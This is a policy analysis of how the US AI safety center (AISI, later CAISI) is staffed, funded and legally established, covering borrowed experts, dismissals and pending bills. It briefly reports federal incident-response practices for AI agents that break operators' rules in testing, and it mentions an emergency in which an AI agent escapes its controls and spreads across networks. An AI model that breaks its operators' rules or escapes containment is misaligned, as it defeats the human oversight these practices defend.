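The informal version is the hardest to see from outside, since it would leave no trace in a staff list or a budget.

Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. None of them pointed to a finding that had already changed.

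The arrangement is separate from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October to coordinate federal work on AI. The force's leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Scott Kupor, the head of OPM. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the force answers to the president and his chief of staff. The article names four leaders, who do not include Kratsios or Cairncross, the two officials to whom the center's officials were supposed to report.

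### Whether the center stopped publishing

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

The claim seems largely right for assessments of AI models but too broad for everything the center does. In 2026 the center published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and in late November the center's assessment of it was still the latest item in the news section of the center's NIST page. That is consistent with a halt over the summer, although the page may not list every publication.

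The center continued to work on guidance after the September order, joining the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on ten voluntary practices for AI developers. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover AI agents that, during training or testing, break an operator's rules without being told to. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down unwanted behavior and making sure an agent is contained before it resumes work. The center drew partly on its own experience of testing frontier models.

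MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a related NIST report from November. The report summarized the May workshop, in which more than 400 people took part, and outlined plans for further guidance. Both publications followed from a task that the Action Plan gave jointly to NIST and the center.

The ten practices describe how a company should respond when an agent misbehaves, but they are not a substitute for test results because they do not identify which company's agents misbehaved in the center's tests.

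The public record of the center's evaluations was always incomplete. The center's agreements with AI companies let it share results with them confidentially, while the Action Plan encouraged it to publish its findings on Chinese models. It could therefore have tested many American models without releasing a report on any of them. Fewer publications might mean that it lacked staff, had been told to keep results private, or was doing more confidential work, and the Associated Press does not establish which.

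### Ten million dollars and an unknown number of people

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. That is about a quarter of the $40.1 million that NIST wanted for AISI in fiscal 2025, before the Action Plan gave the center seventeen more tasks. The Associated Press puts the center's funding at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. Kratsios told the House committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

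No reliable headcount for the center is public. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" but gives no number, and NIST has not published one in its budget requests, recruitment notices or slides. Any estimate not backed by a staff list, a budget document or an official's confirmation is a guess.

The budget sets a rough upper limit on how many employees the center could fund itself. At the $173,000 per full-time post implied by NIST's 2025 request, $10 million would pay for about 58 people and nothing else. The actual number of such posts was probably well below that, because technical staff near the federal pay ceiling cost more and the center also had to pay for computing and other expenses. The limit excludes borrowed staff on another employer's payroll and anyone NIST paid from a different part of its budget.

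## What the case shows about institutions built on temporary staff

Most arguments about AISI's staffing concern how quickly it let the institute start, how easily its staff could be removed, whether short service brings better expertise, and whose interests temporary staff bring with them. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised AISI, has spoken about several of these from experience. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Reich (2025) said he served from April 2024 to January 17, 2025, the last Friday before Trump's inauguration. He therefore left before the dismissals at NIST and before AISI became CAISI.

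### Speed

Borrowed experts needed no vacant post and sometimes no federal salary, so AISI could start work despite NIST's hiring freeze.

Reich's case fits this argument well. Stanford lent him to the government during his sabbatical, and he worked at AISI full time. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, and he called AISI's money "couch change" from the Commerce budget. He also said it was strange that American law lets universities and foundations pay for people to work as federal employees. He did not name the law, but his description matches the IPA, so he was very probably on an IPA assignment with Stanford paying his whole salary.

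The institute produced results fairly quickly. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) dates AISI's launch to February 2024. On August 29, less than seven months later, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave it access to major new models from both companies before and after release. By January 2025, it also had the first results of its agent hijacking experiments.

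Permanent hiring might not have been much slower, though. Cui and colleagues report that the government took an average of 106 days to fill a job through competitive hiring in 2017. At that pace, a search that opened on the day Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director would have ended in late May, three months before the agreements. But many candidates waited six months or more, and over half of the searches that used a competitive examination ended without a hire. Borrowing takes time too, usually three to six months for an IPA assignment, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

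It is also hard to credit borrowed staff with the agreements. Reich said that model testing fell mainly to Paul Christiano, and he described the company agreements as part of that work. Christiano's type of appointment is unknown. Reich himself worked on other things, including helping to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members.

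The companies had their own reasons to move quickly. The White House had already negotiated voluntary access to new models with them in 2023, before AISI existed. Reich had no part in those talks but doubted that they had been difficult, because outside tests let a company say that it was not just evaluating itself and might help it if something later went wrong. The 2024 agreements were also memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. Willing companies can sign such a document faster than a contract.

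The dates show that a small, mixed staff could do useful work within a year, but they are weak evidence that a permanent staff would have taken longer. The savings are clearer. At the rate NIST budgeted for a new post, employing Reich for nine months would have cost NIST about $130,000. That is only 2% of the $6 million it was spending on AISI in 2024, but several such loans would have saved a meaningful amount.

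Cui and colleagues found two earlier offices that started in a similar way. The Obama administration's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team, known as the "nudge unit", at first had only IPA assignees on its staff, before Congress funded it. Assignees also filled much of the early staff of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds speculative biomedical research. In both cases, officials used borrowed experts to prove that a new office was worth having. AISI got through that stage too, but by 2026 its successor still had neither a larger budget nor a law authorizing it.

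### Fragility

The main argument against AISI's staffing goes like this:

1. New leaders could quickly dismiss most of AISI's own employees, who were on probation, and could send its borrowed staff home.
2. No law required the government to have an AI safety institute, so nobody had to replace the people who left.
3. An administration could therefore empty AISI without asking Congress.

#### What the advocates said

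The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) on February 19, the day of the first reports. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that AISI's experts were on probation only because the government had just begun serious work on AI safety, and so had only recently hired them from the private sector. He took no position on dismissing probationary staff in other departments. At NIST, he thought dismissals would save a trivial amount and harm national security immensely, and he asked the administration to make exceptions.

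In his statement, he treats probation as a sign that the work was new, which is a good answer to anyone who took it as a sign of poor performance. He went too far in calling AISI the only office protecting the country against catastrophe, since other departments work on biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Kelly had made a narrower claim when she left. According to Meyer, she wrote that no other group in the government could match AISI's technical skill.

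Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, was more worried about people who had not joined yet. He argued that AI experts considering a government job might reconsider once they saw how little security it offered. Losing them would be a problem for the government, which had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 under Biden's "talent surge" and wanted to hire more than 500 others by September 2025.

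Frazier also compared the planned dismissals with the 205 people who, by his figure, received AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because the 497 people on NIST's reported list included CHIPS staff and postdocs in other fields. But his point about recruitment would hold even if NIST had dismissed nobody.

Frazier expected supporters of the cuts to reply that getting rid of cautious staff would speed up American AI. He answered that NIST gives technical advice and carries out policies that others choose, rather than setting the country's AI priorities. This is more convincing for chips and technical standards than for AISI, which, as he acknowledged, Biden had created to pursue a particular approach to AI. He called cuts there "less of a surprise". But he thought the new administration would still need researchers who could tell it where to invest, and that a weaker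 federal government might encourage the states to regulate AI themselves.

Dean Ball, a critic of Biden's AI policy, defended AISI. He wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from bias and misinformation to extinction. He thought AISI itself had avoided this and said it had published nothing he would call "woke". He also pointed to its strong technical staff, its agreements with the leading companies, and its lack of regulatory power.

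Ball argued mainly that if the administration closed AISI, someone would have to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere, with as little interruption as possible. He thought the government needed to know whether AI models could help malicious people cause a catastrophe, and AISI was already finding out. He saw no point in starting again and wanted AISI to have more money. In the longer term, he hoped it would help other organizations build tests for ordinary uses of AI, such as updating hospital records.

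#### Why the technical staff survived

In an essay that had appeared by March 6, 2025, three days after the dismissals at NIST, Ball wrote that the threat to AISI "did not come to fruition". This is the best evidence against the fragility argument, because the administration could have removed nearly all of AISI's own employees but seems to have left the technical staff alone.

Ball's reasoning may help explain why. A team that is useful to both parties and expensive to replace has some protection, even if its members have very little. Reich made a similar point in his March 11 talk. AISI had focused on national security, and he thought the new administration had as much reason as the old one to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

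The staff kept their jobs because someone chose to keep them, and nothing in their terms of employment would have prevented a different choice. That protection lasts only as long as officials consider the work valuable. AISI's defenders also had only days to make their case, while people elsewhere at NIST were already receiving verbal notices.

A threat can also make people leave even if no one is dismissed. Reich seriously considered staying, but he left partly because he wanted to use the rest of his sabbatical for his own projects and partly because he was unsure what would happen to AISI. He decided this before OPM asked agencies for lists of probationary employees, so the change of president was enough to unsettle him.

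But he is only one person, and he had a job at Stanford to return to. As far as he knew in March, the great majority of AISI's staff were still there, and the few others who had left had done so voluntarily. He had been gone for almost two months by then and may have missed some departures. Still, his account doesn't suggest that the threat caused a mass departure.

#### Permanent employees left too

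An administration can shrink an established workforce without Congress by paying people to leave and making them doubt that their jobs will last. NIST had about 420 fewer employees by May 2025, and most of those who left probably did so voluntarily. This weakens the fragility argument, which depends on permanent staff being harder to remove.

An established employee can turn down the offer and stay, but the agency can easily dismiss a probationer who turns it down.

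Larger cuts can also require Congress to agree. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Haley Stevens said that the administration's proposed budget would take $325 million from NIST and eliminate about 500 jobs, almost the same number as in the February 2025 forecast, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). The administration had to ask Congress for the budget cut, but it could have dismissed the probationers on its own.

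### Rotation

Short service, which Michael Kratsios called "tours of duty", can also be an advantage. Knowledge of the most advanced AI models goes out of date quickly, and the people who have it mostly work at companies and universities. Some of them might come for a year or two.

Cui and colleagues found the same reasoning at the National Science Foundation, which wanted a "constant flow of new ideas" from working researchers. The number of IPA assignees there nearly doubled between 1999 and 2023. Temporary assignments also let academics keep the security and benefits of their university jobs. The study quotes a federal personnel official who told Congress in 1989 that academics are reluctant to give these up.

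Supporters of rotation often point to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Its program managers serve limited terms, and Cui and colleagues cite a 2015 review that put IPA rotators at about half of DARPA's staff. DARPA has been running since 1958, so an agency can last for decades while its staff keeps changing.

A new program manager at DARPA joins an agency that already has a budget, a legal basis and colleagues who know how it works. AISI could use NIST's administration, but nearly everyone doing its own work had arrived within the past year. If they had all left together, almost nobody would have remained to teach their successors.

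DARPA's managers mainly choose and oversee research that other organizations carry out, whereas AISI had to run tests itself and compare each new model with earlier ones. Small changes in a test's setup can change the result, so it helps if the people who ran the last test are still there. Good code and records can partly make up for losing those people, if someone has had time to write them.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, is a better example of an office that depends on temporary people. According to Cui and colleagues, in 2020 it had 21 career employees, four political appointees and 46 people on other arrangements, including 34 on detail. Almost two-thirds of its staff were temporary or borrowed, even without counting the political appointees. The three previous administrations had also relied on dozens of temporary staff there. But the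 office mostly gives advice, and it can use the White House's authority to borrow people. A laboratory that has to maintain its own tests may find it harder to rely on temporary staff.

Some people also served only briefly at AISI and CAISI. Reich stayed for nine months and Kelly for just under a year. Chris Fall headed CAISI for three months and Collin Burns for only days. Nobody planned Fall's and Burns's terms as ordinary tours of duty, and the technical jobs that NIST advertised could last up to four years. A four-year term gives someone time to learn the job, do it and train a successor, but only if they can count on staying.

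In January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked Kratsios how the administration could recruit technologists for a new program, the US Tech Force, after dismissing so many the year before. Kratsios called the two "separate issues", according to Government Executive, and pointed to private companies' support. Firms such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir would in effect lend employees to the government for a limited time and guarantee them a job afterwards.

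The Tech Force guarantee is only a partial answer, because it protects people who keep ties to industry. An Oracle engineer with a guaranteed job has little to fear from dismissal, but someone who would have to resign from an AI company to join CAISI has much more to lose, and the 2025 dismissals give that person good reason to hesitate.

### Independence

A borrowed expert will probably return to their other employer, which may still be paying them, so they may favor it, perhaps without meaning to. The worry is greatest when the expert's decisions can make that employer richer, and much smaller when the work is basic research.

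#### What the Stanford study found

Cui and colleagues give the fullest account of this problem. They drew on audits, budget documents and internal policies to trace how agencies have used the IPA since 1970. They also collected about 175 assignments from public records requests and news reports, and interviewed current and former officials. The federal government publishes no full list of IPA assignees, so their examples show what agencies do but not how often they do it.

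They found four main uses of the Act: staffing federal offices, filling senior posts, carrying out specific projects, and helping state, local and tribal governments. They argue that the risks depend on the use. A professor who analyzes data for a few hours a week needs less supervision than one who runs an office or hands out grants.

Two cases at other agencies show how serious conflicts of interest can be when government borrows staff. In the 1990s, a manager on loan to the Defense Department from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million in procurement, of which about $11 million went to Livermore. His office sought an ethics waiver only after he had started work. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, an official on an IPA assignment from 2011 to 2014 ran the division that developed rules for public housing bodies while she was also deputy director of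 a nonprofit that represented those bodies. The department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

The study also covers a dispute about AI policy. In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, was funding people on assignment at the White House science office. His philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, replied that the office was chronically short of money and that several nonprofits had pooled funds to support fellowships in government. In December Politico reported that Schmidt was helping fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley began reviewing the IPA, citing Schmidt's large investments in technology companies.

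Outside pay of this kind is generally legal. Federal law normally bars employees from taking a salary from anyone else for their government work, but the Office of Government Ethics accepts cost-sharing under the IPA. Someone on full-time leave from a university may also work on general rules that affect that university. So either Reich or Russell could have helped write guidance for all AI developers, even if his university stood to gain from it.

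Cui and colleagues also considered whether assignees hold too much power. The Constitution requires a formal appointment for "officers", who hold continuing positions and exercise significant authority. Most assignees have temporary, custom roles that probably fall outside this rule. AISI's assignees were probably well outside it, because the institute could not regulate anyone.

The authors ended up supporting the practice, calling it "vastly superior to not governing at all". That is a fair comparison for an agency that cannot fill a job any other way, but it doesn't settle whether an agency with enough money should borrow someone or hire them.

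#### Whose interests at AISI?

No known conflict of this kind arose at AISI. Stanford and the University of Southern California were not leading developers of the models AISI tested, and the IPA did not let AI companies lend staff. Critics of Christiano objected to his ties to effective altruism, which he would still have had as a permanent employee.

The Tech Force could create sharper conflicts of interest. If Meta lent an engineer to CAISI, the engineer might test a competitor's unreleased model and then return to Meta. Ethics rules could keep the engineer away from some of the work, but each restriction would make the loan less useful. There is no public evidence that any Tech Force recruit has worked at CAISI.

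Full-time government employees can also be thinking about their next job. Ball's career after his essay shows how people move in this field. He spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. He later joined OpenAI to build a team working on its policy for advanced AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. On this evidence, neither move was improper, and he never worked at AISI. But a government that relies on short-term staff will see more people move between writing AI policy and working for the companies it affects.

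AISI as an institution also depended on those companies. They gave it access voluntarily, and Reich worried that they would use its tests as an official endorsement of safety. He and his colleagues kept having to explain that AISI tested only for a few specific risks. Permanent staff would have needed the companies' cooperation just as much.

#### Political pressure

Permanent employees have no outside employer to please. After probation, they can also appeal a dismissal, so they risk less when they refuse to change a finding. This is the best argument for permanent staff at an institution whose results may embarrass the government or a powerful company.

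Job protection doesn't give employees control over what the agency publishes. Their superiors can still hold back a report or move them to other work. In 2026, some CAISI officials reportedly answered informally to the White House, an arrangement that could affect permanent and temporary employees in much the same way.

A tenured professor on loan may find it easier to stand up to political superiors, with a secure job to return to. But that outside job also raises doubts about the professor's loyalties. Cui and colleagues argue that assignees may be less accountable to the president than ordinary federal employees because they keep another employer.

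New employees on probation are in the weakest position. They can lose their only job for displeasing a superior, and if they came from industry, they may expect to go back there. Burns reportedly lost his post at CAISI because of his past job at Anthropic.

### Temporary staff, little money and no statute

AISI's staff had insecure jobs, its budget was small and no law established it, so it is difficult to tell from its history alone how much each of these mattered. Comparing it with bodies that had a different combination helps.

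The CHIPS offices at NIST had a 2022 law and tens of billions of dollars behind them. Reich contrasted their sizable team with that of AISI, which Congress had never authorized. But most of the CHIPS staff were also new, and CHIPS staff reportedly made up more than half of the people NIST dismissed on March 3, 2025. The law and the large budget allowed the offices to hire more people but did not make the new employees' jobs more secure. The law did protect the program itself, because the administration could not repeal it.

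Lack of money is the most likely reason AISI stayed small. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has pressed for more funding, told Kratsios in July 2026 that CAISI needed closer to $100 million a year, about ten times its budget, according to FedScoop. Making every job permanent would not have closed that gap, and might have made AISI more cautious about hiring, since it could not be sure of paying the same people the following year.

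The Associated Press reported that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which would give the UK institute roughly $80 million a year. It can hire many more people and buy more computing than CAISI, whatever contracts it uses, so a comparison of the two institutes' results would mostly measure the difference in money. Testing the effect of fixed terms and secondments would require knowing what share of each institute's staff is on them, and no such count exists for AISI.

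More money did not protect the UK institute's mission from a change in politics. In February 2025, days after the Paris AI summit, the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation, according to Meyer. Reich thought this was little more than rebranding. The American institute went through a similar change four months later.

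## Proposals for a more durable staff

Since 2024, members of Congress from both parties have tried to establish the center in law. Such a law could affect the staff by requiring the government to have a center, promising it money, or changing how it hires people and how easily it can dismiss them. The main bills would require the government to have a center, but they offer limited money and almost no extra job security.

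### The bills and their status

Senator Maria Cantwell introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* in April 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, according to MeriTalk, and sent its final text to the full Senate in December. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senator Todd Young introduced a new version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, on February 26, 2026, and it went to the same committee.

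The House Science Committee approved its own bill in 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* reported, but that bill lapsed too. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a successor, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 18, 2026. The committee approved it 29 to 0 later that month.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that the House had not yet voted on the bill. Obernolte said it could become part of a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. That would leave the Senate very little time, because this Congress ends in early January 2027.

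### What a statute would secure

Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. At a House hearing before he introduced the bill, he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supported writing the center into law, though he wanted it to focus on standards.

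A June 16 draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The committee later adopted a substitute text, which it described as making "conforming and technical changes".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed AISI's name and mission with an announcement. Under Obernolte's draft, only Congress could change the center's legal name or main duties, or abolish it. But the draft sets no minimum number of staff and lets the secretary decide how many are necessary, so an unsympathetic secretary could comply with the law by appointing a director and a handful of employees.

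The law would also be temporary, expiring five years after enactment. If it were enacted in early 2027, someone who started a four-year appointment in 2029 could still be working at the center when the law expired. Commerce could presumably keep the center running without the law, as it does now.

The draft would require the secretary to appoint a director within three months, which would matter for a center that had no permanent head in November 2026. However, the deadline applies only to the first appointment. The draft also gives the director no fixed term and no protection from removal, so Collin Burns could have lost the post just as quickly under this law.

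The director would gain the power to decide whether to publish the center's evaluations and to send advice directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. Companies could still block publication of information they had supplied. A director who feared dismissal might also be reluctant to publish an unwelcome finding.

The Senate bills would do less to make the staff more durable. Cantwell's original text provided for a director and allowed the director to hire full-time employees, but the committee removed both provisions. Young's 2026 bill also creates the center without a director's post. The 2024 bill set terms of up to five years for the board of a new foundation to support NIST, but not for anyone running the institute.

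### The money in H.R. 9363

Obernolte's draft authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice what the center received in fiscal 2026. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money, so appropriators could still give the center less, or nothing.

An earlier discussion draft, which he and Representative Lori Trahan released on June 4, proposed $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The total then fell from $300 million to $120 million, spread over six years.

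When the committee considered the bill, Obernolte offered an amendment to restore the $100 million but withdrew it. FedScoop reported that he thought nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The committee put off the question of funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

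The House Science Committee expanded the center's work by voice vote, without increasing its funding. It added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and studies of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

### How many people the money could support

A rough calculation gives an idea of what these sums would mean for staffing. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Salary:** $103,490 to $191,900, the range in AISI's November 2024 notice for model testers. The middle of the range is about $147,700.
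- **Benefits and overheads:** another 50% of salary. This is an assumption, not a rate published by NIST.
- **Share spent on people:** half the budget, with the rest going on computing, contracts and other costs.

On these assumptions, each employee would cost about $155,000 at the bottom of the range, $222,000 in the middle and $288,000 at the top.

| Annual budget | Available for staff | Everyone at the top of the range | Everyone in the middle | Everyone at the bottom |
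| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $5 million | 17 people | 23 people | 32 people |
| $20 million | $10 million | 35 people | 45 people | 64 people |
| $100 million | $50 million | 174 people | 226 people | 322 people |

A budget of $20 million might support about 45 people, and $100 million might support more than 200. These are not estimates of the center's actual staff, because they leave out anyone on another employer's payroll and use 2024 salaries for budgets that would begin in fiscal 2027.

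The number of employees a budget can support depends most on the share spent on staff. In its fiscal 2025 request, NIST planned to spend only about 12% of the increase for AI on new employees. At that rate, a mid-range estimate is that $20 million would support about 11 people and $100 million about 54. More money could go mainly to computing and outside contracts, leaving a small permanent team to manage them.

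### Special hiring powers

Direct-hire authority does not lift NIST's normal pay ceiling, which left AISI little room to compete with AI companies for senior specialists.

Obernolte's draft would let the secretary hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual rules on appointment, job classification and pay. Their basic pay could exceed NIST's normal ceiling, up to a limit tied to the vice president's salary.

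Even at $195,200 each, the normal pay ceiling in 2025, those 15 people would cost about $4.4 million with the same 50% allowance. That is nearly half of the $10 million for staff in the $20 million example.

The limit's wording is also unclear. It covers appointments under the whole subsection, which includes the secretary's general power to hire employees for the center. Read literally, it might cap all hiring under the subsection at 15. Obernolte probably meant it to cover only the specially paid experts, and NIST could still use its other hiring powers. He offered an amendment to let the center hire enough technical experts to do its work, but withdrew that too.

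The Senate bills would build on a similar power that NIST already has to hire experts. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, that power comes from the CHIPS and Science Act and expires in 2027. Both the 2024 bill and Young's 2026 version would raise the number of experts from 15 to 30 and extend the power to December 30, 2035. But the 30 posts would be for NIST as a whole, so the center would have to compete with other programs for them.

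These powers might help the center recruit people, but neither Obernolte's draft nor Young's bill sets a minimum length of appointment for the special experts or gives them extra protection from dismissal.

### What would change for borrowed staff

Neither bill would end the use of borrowed staff. Obernolte's draft would let the center exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries. The secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on gaps in the center's workforce, including any recommendations for filling them through fellowships or with people on rotation from other agencies or outside organizations.

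The 2024 Senate bill proposed a foundation that could have given NIST's associates stipends, health insurance, housing and travel money. These associates include guest researchers, who usually receive no pay from NIST. The support would have made a long visit possible for researchers whose employers would not fund one, though it would not have given them a federal job.

Young's 2026 bill puts more emphasis on oversight. It would apply to "temporary fellows", meaning anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before starting AI work under the law, each fellow would have to sign a certificate promising not to perform inherently governmental functions, such as deciding agency policy. The head of the agency would also sign it, then send copies to Congress and the White House budget office.

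The certificate would clearly cover guest researchers, and it would probably cover professors on IPA details, because their universities still employ them. It would not cover federal employees on detail from other agencies. Someone like Adam Russell could still draft a strategy, but the certificate would make it harder to put an outsider in charge of decisions.

An inspector general would also have to count the agency's temporary fellows every year and report who paid them, what work they did and which legal authority the agency had used. Nobody has published this information for AISI. The report would go to Congress and the budget office, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it. It would still help lawmakers judge how far the center depends on borrowed staff.

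The certificates could slow down recruitment, though, because a visitor could not start until the head of the agency had signed.

### Bringing in experts during a crisis

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI looked instead at how to bring in outside specialists within days or weeks of an AI emergency. Such an emergency could be the theft of a powerful model, or an AI agent that escapes its controls and spreads across networks.

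The institute concluded that most of the necessary experts work outside government. It thought keeping hundreds of them on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive and probably impossible under existing pay limits. It considered permanent hiring important but treated it as a separate task.

Of the hiring routes that already exist, it found three the most promising:

- IPA assignments let the government share the cost with the home employer, but for-profit companies cannot take part.
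- Expert and consultant appointments can bring in people from companies, but they may not do work that regular employees already do. At the center, this might rule out routine model testing.
- Schedule A appointments, which are exceptions to competitive hiring, allow a wider range of work. However, the home employer cannot share the cost, so a specialist from an AI company might have to take a large pay cut.

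All three are too slow for a crisis, and security clearances can take even longer. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, and past drug use can disqualify or discourage applicants.

Delays in getting security clearances would affect the center's regular staff too, because Obernolte's draft provides for both classified and unclassified tests. An employee who needed a high-level clearance could spend much of a one-year trial period waiting for it.

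The institute found several other barriers. Many specialists own shares in AI companies, and selling them for a few months of public service is unattractive. Hiring managers may not know enough about AI to judge candidates. Employers may also refuse to lend their best people during a crisis, when they need them most.

Its most ambitious recommendation was a national AI reserve corps, whose members would already have passed security checks and trained together. They would serve for short periods, with pay and job protections similar to those of military reservists. The possible hosts were NIST, the White House, and the energy and homeland security departments. The institute thought that, of its six recommendations, only this one might be enough on its own.

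It also advised agencies to list the experts they already employ, arrange contracts they could activate in an emergency, speed up clearances, and improve their ability to recruit. For private-sector experts, it suggested either creating a new hiring authority or allowing AI companies to lend staff under the IPA, with safeguards against undue influence.

A reserve corps could help with a sudden increase in work, but the center would still need regular employees to maintain its tests and direct the reservists. Letting companies lend staff could create the same conflicts of interest as the Tech Force.

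### Cost, rigidity and dismissals

A larger center could take money from NIST's other research programs, depending on how Congress funds it. NIST's research programs received $857 million in fiscal 2024. If Congress authorized $100 million a year for the center but told NIST to take it from a research budget of that size, other programs would lose about 12%. NIST funded AISI from its existing research budget in 2024, so its other scientists would have reason to worry.

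A large permanent staff is harder to justify when the center's workload is uncertain, and a specialist hired to test today's models may lack the skills to test later ones. Supporters of short "tours of duty" would rather keep bringing in new people. A modest permanent team with rotating specialists would reduce both problems, as long as the permanent employees did not all have to leave at once.

A statute's list of duties can also become a burden. Young's bill gives the center 17 functions, including a list of high-priority occupations for AI training and a study of how the government could use AI to fight fraud. A small office might have to spend time on these even when testing a new model was more urgent. Obernolte's draft is more flexible because it lets the center decide which advanced systems it covers and revise that decision later.

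But a statute does little to stop dismissals, as the cuts at the CHIPS offices showed in 2025. New staff at the center would still need a certificate to keep their jobs after the trial period.

Congress could override that requirement. A bill could let employees keep their jobs by default after a trial period, or require the agency to give a performance-based reason for dismissing them. The personnel clauses in Obernolte's draft and Young's bill do neither.
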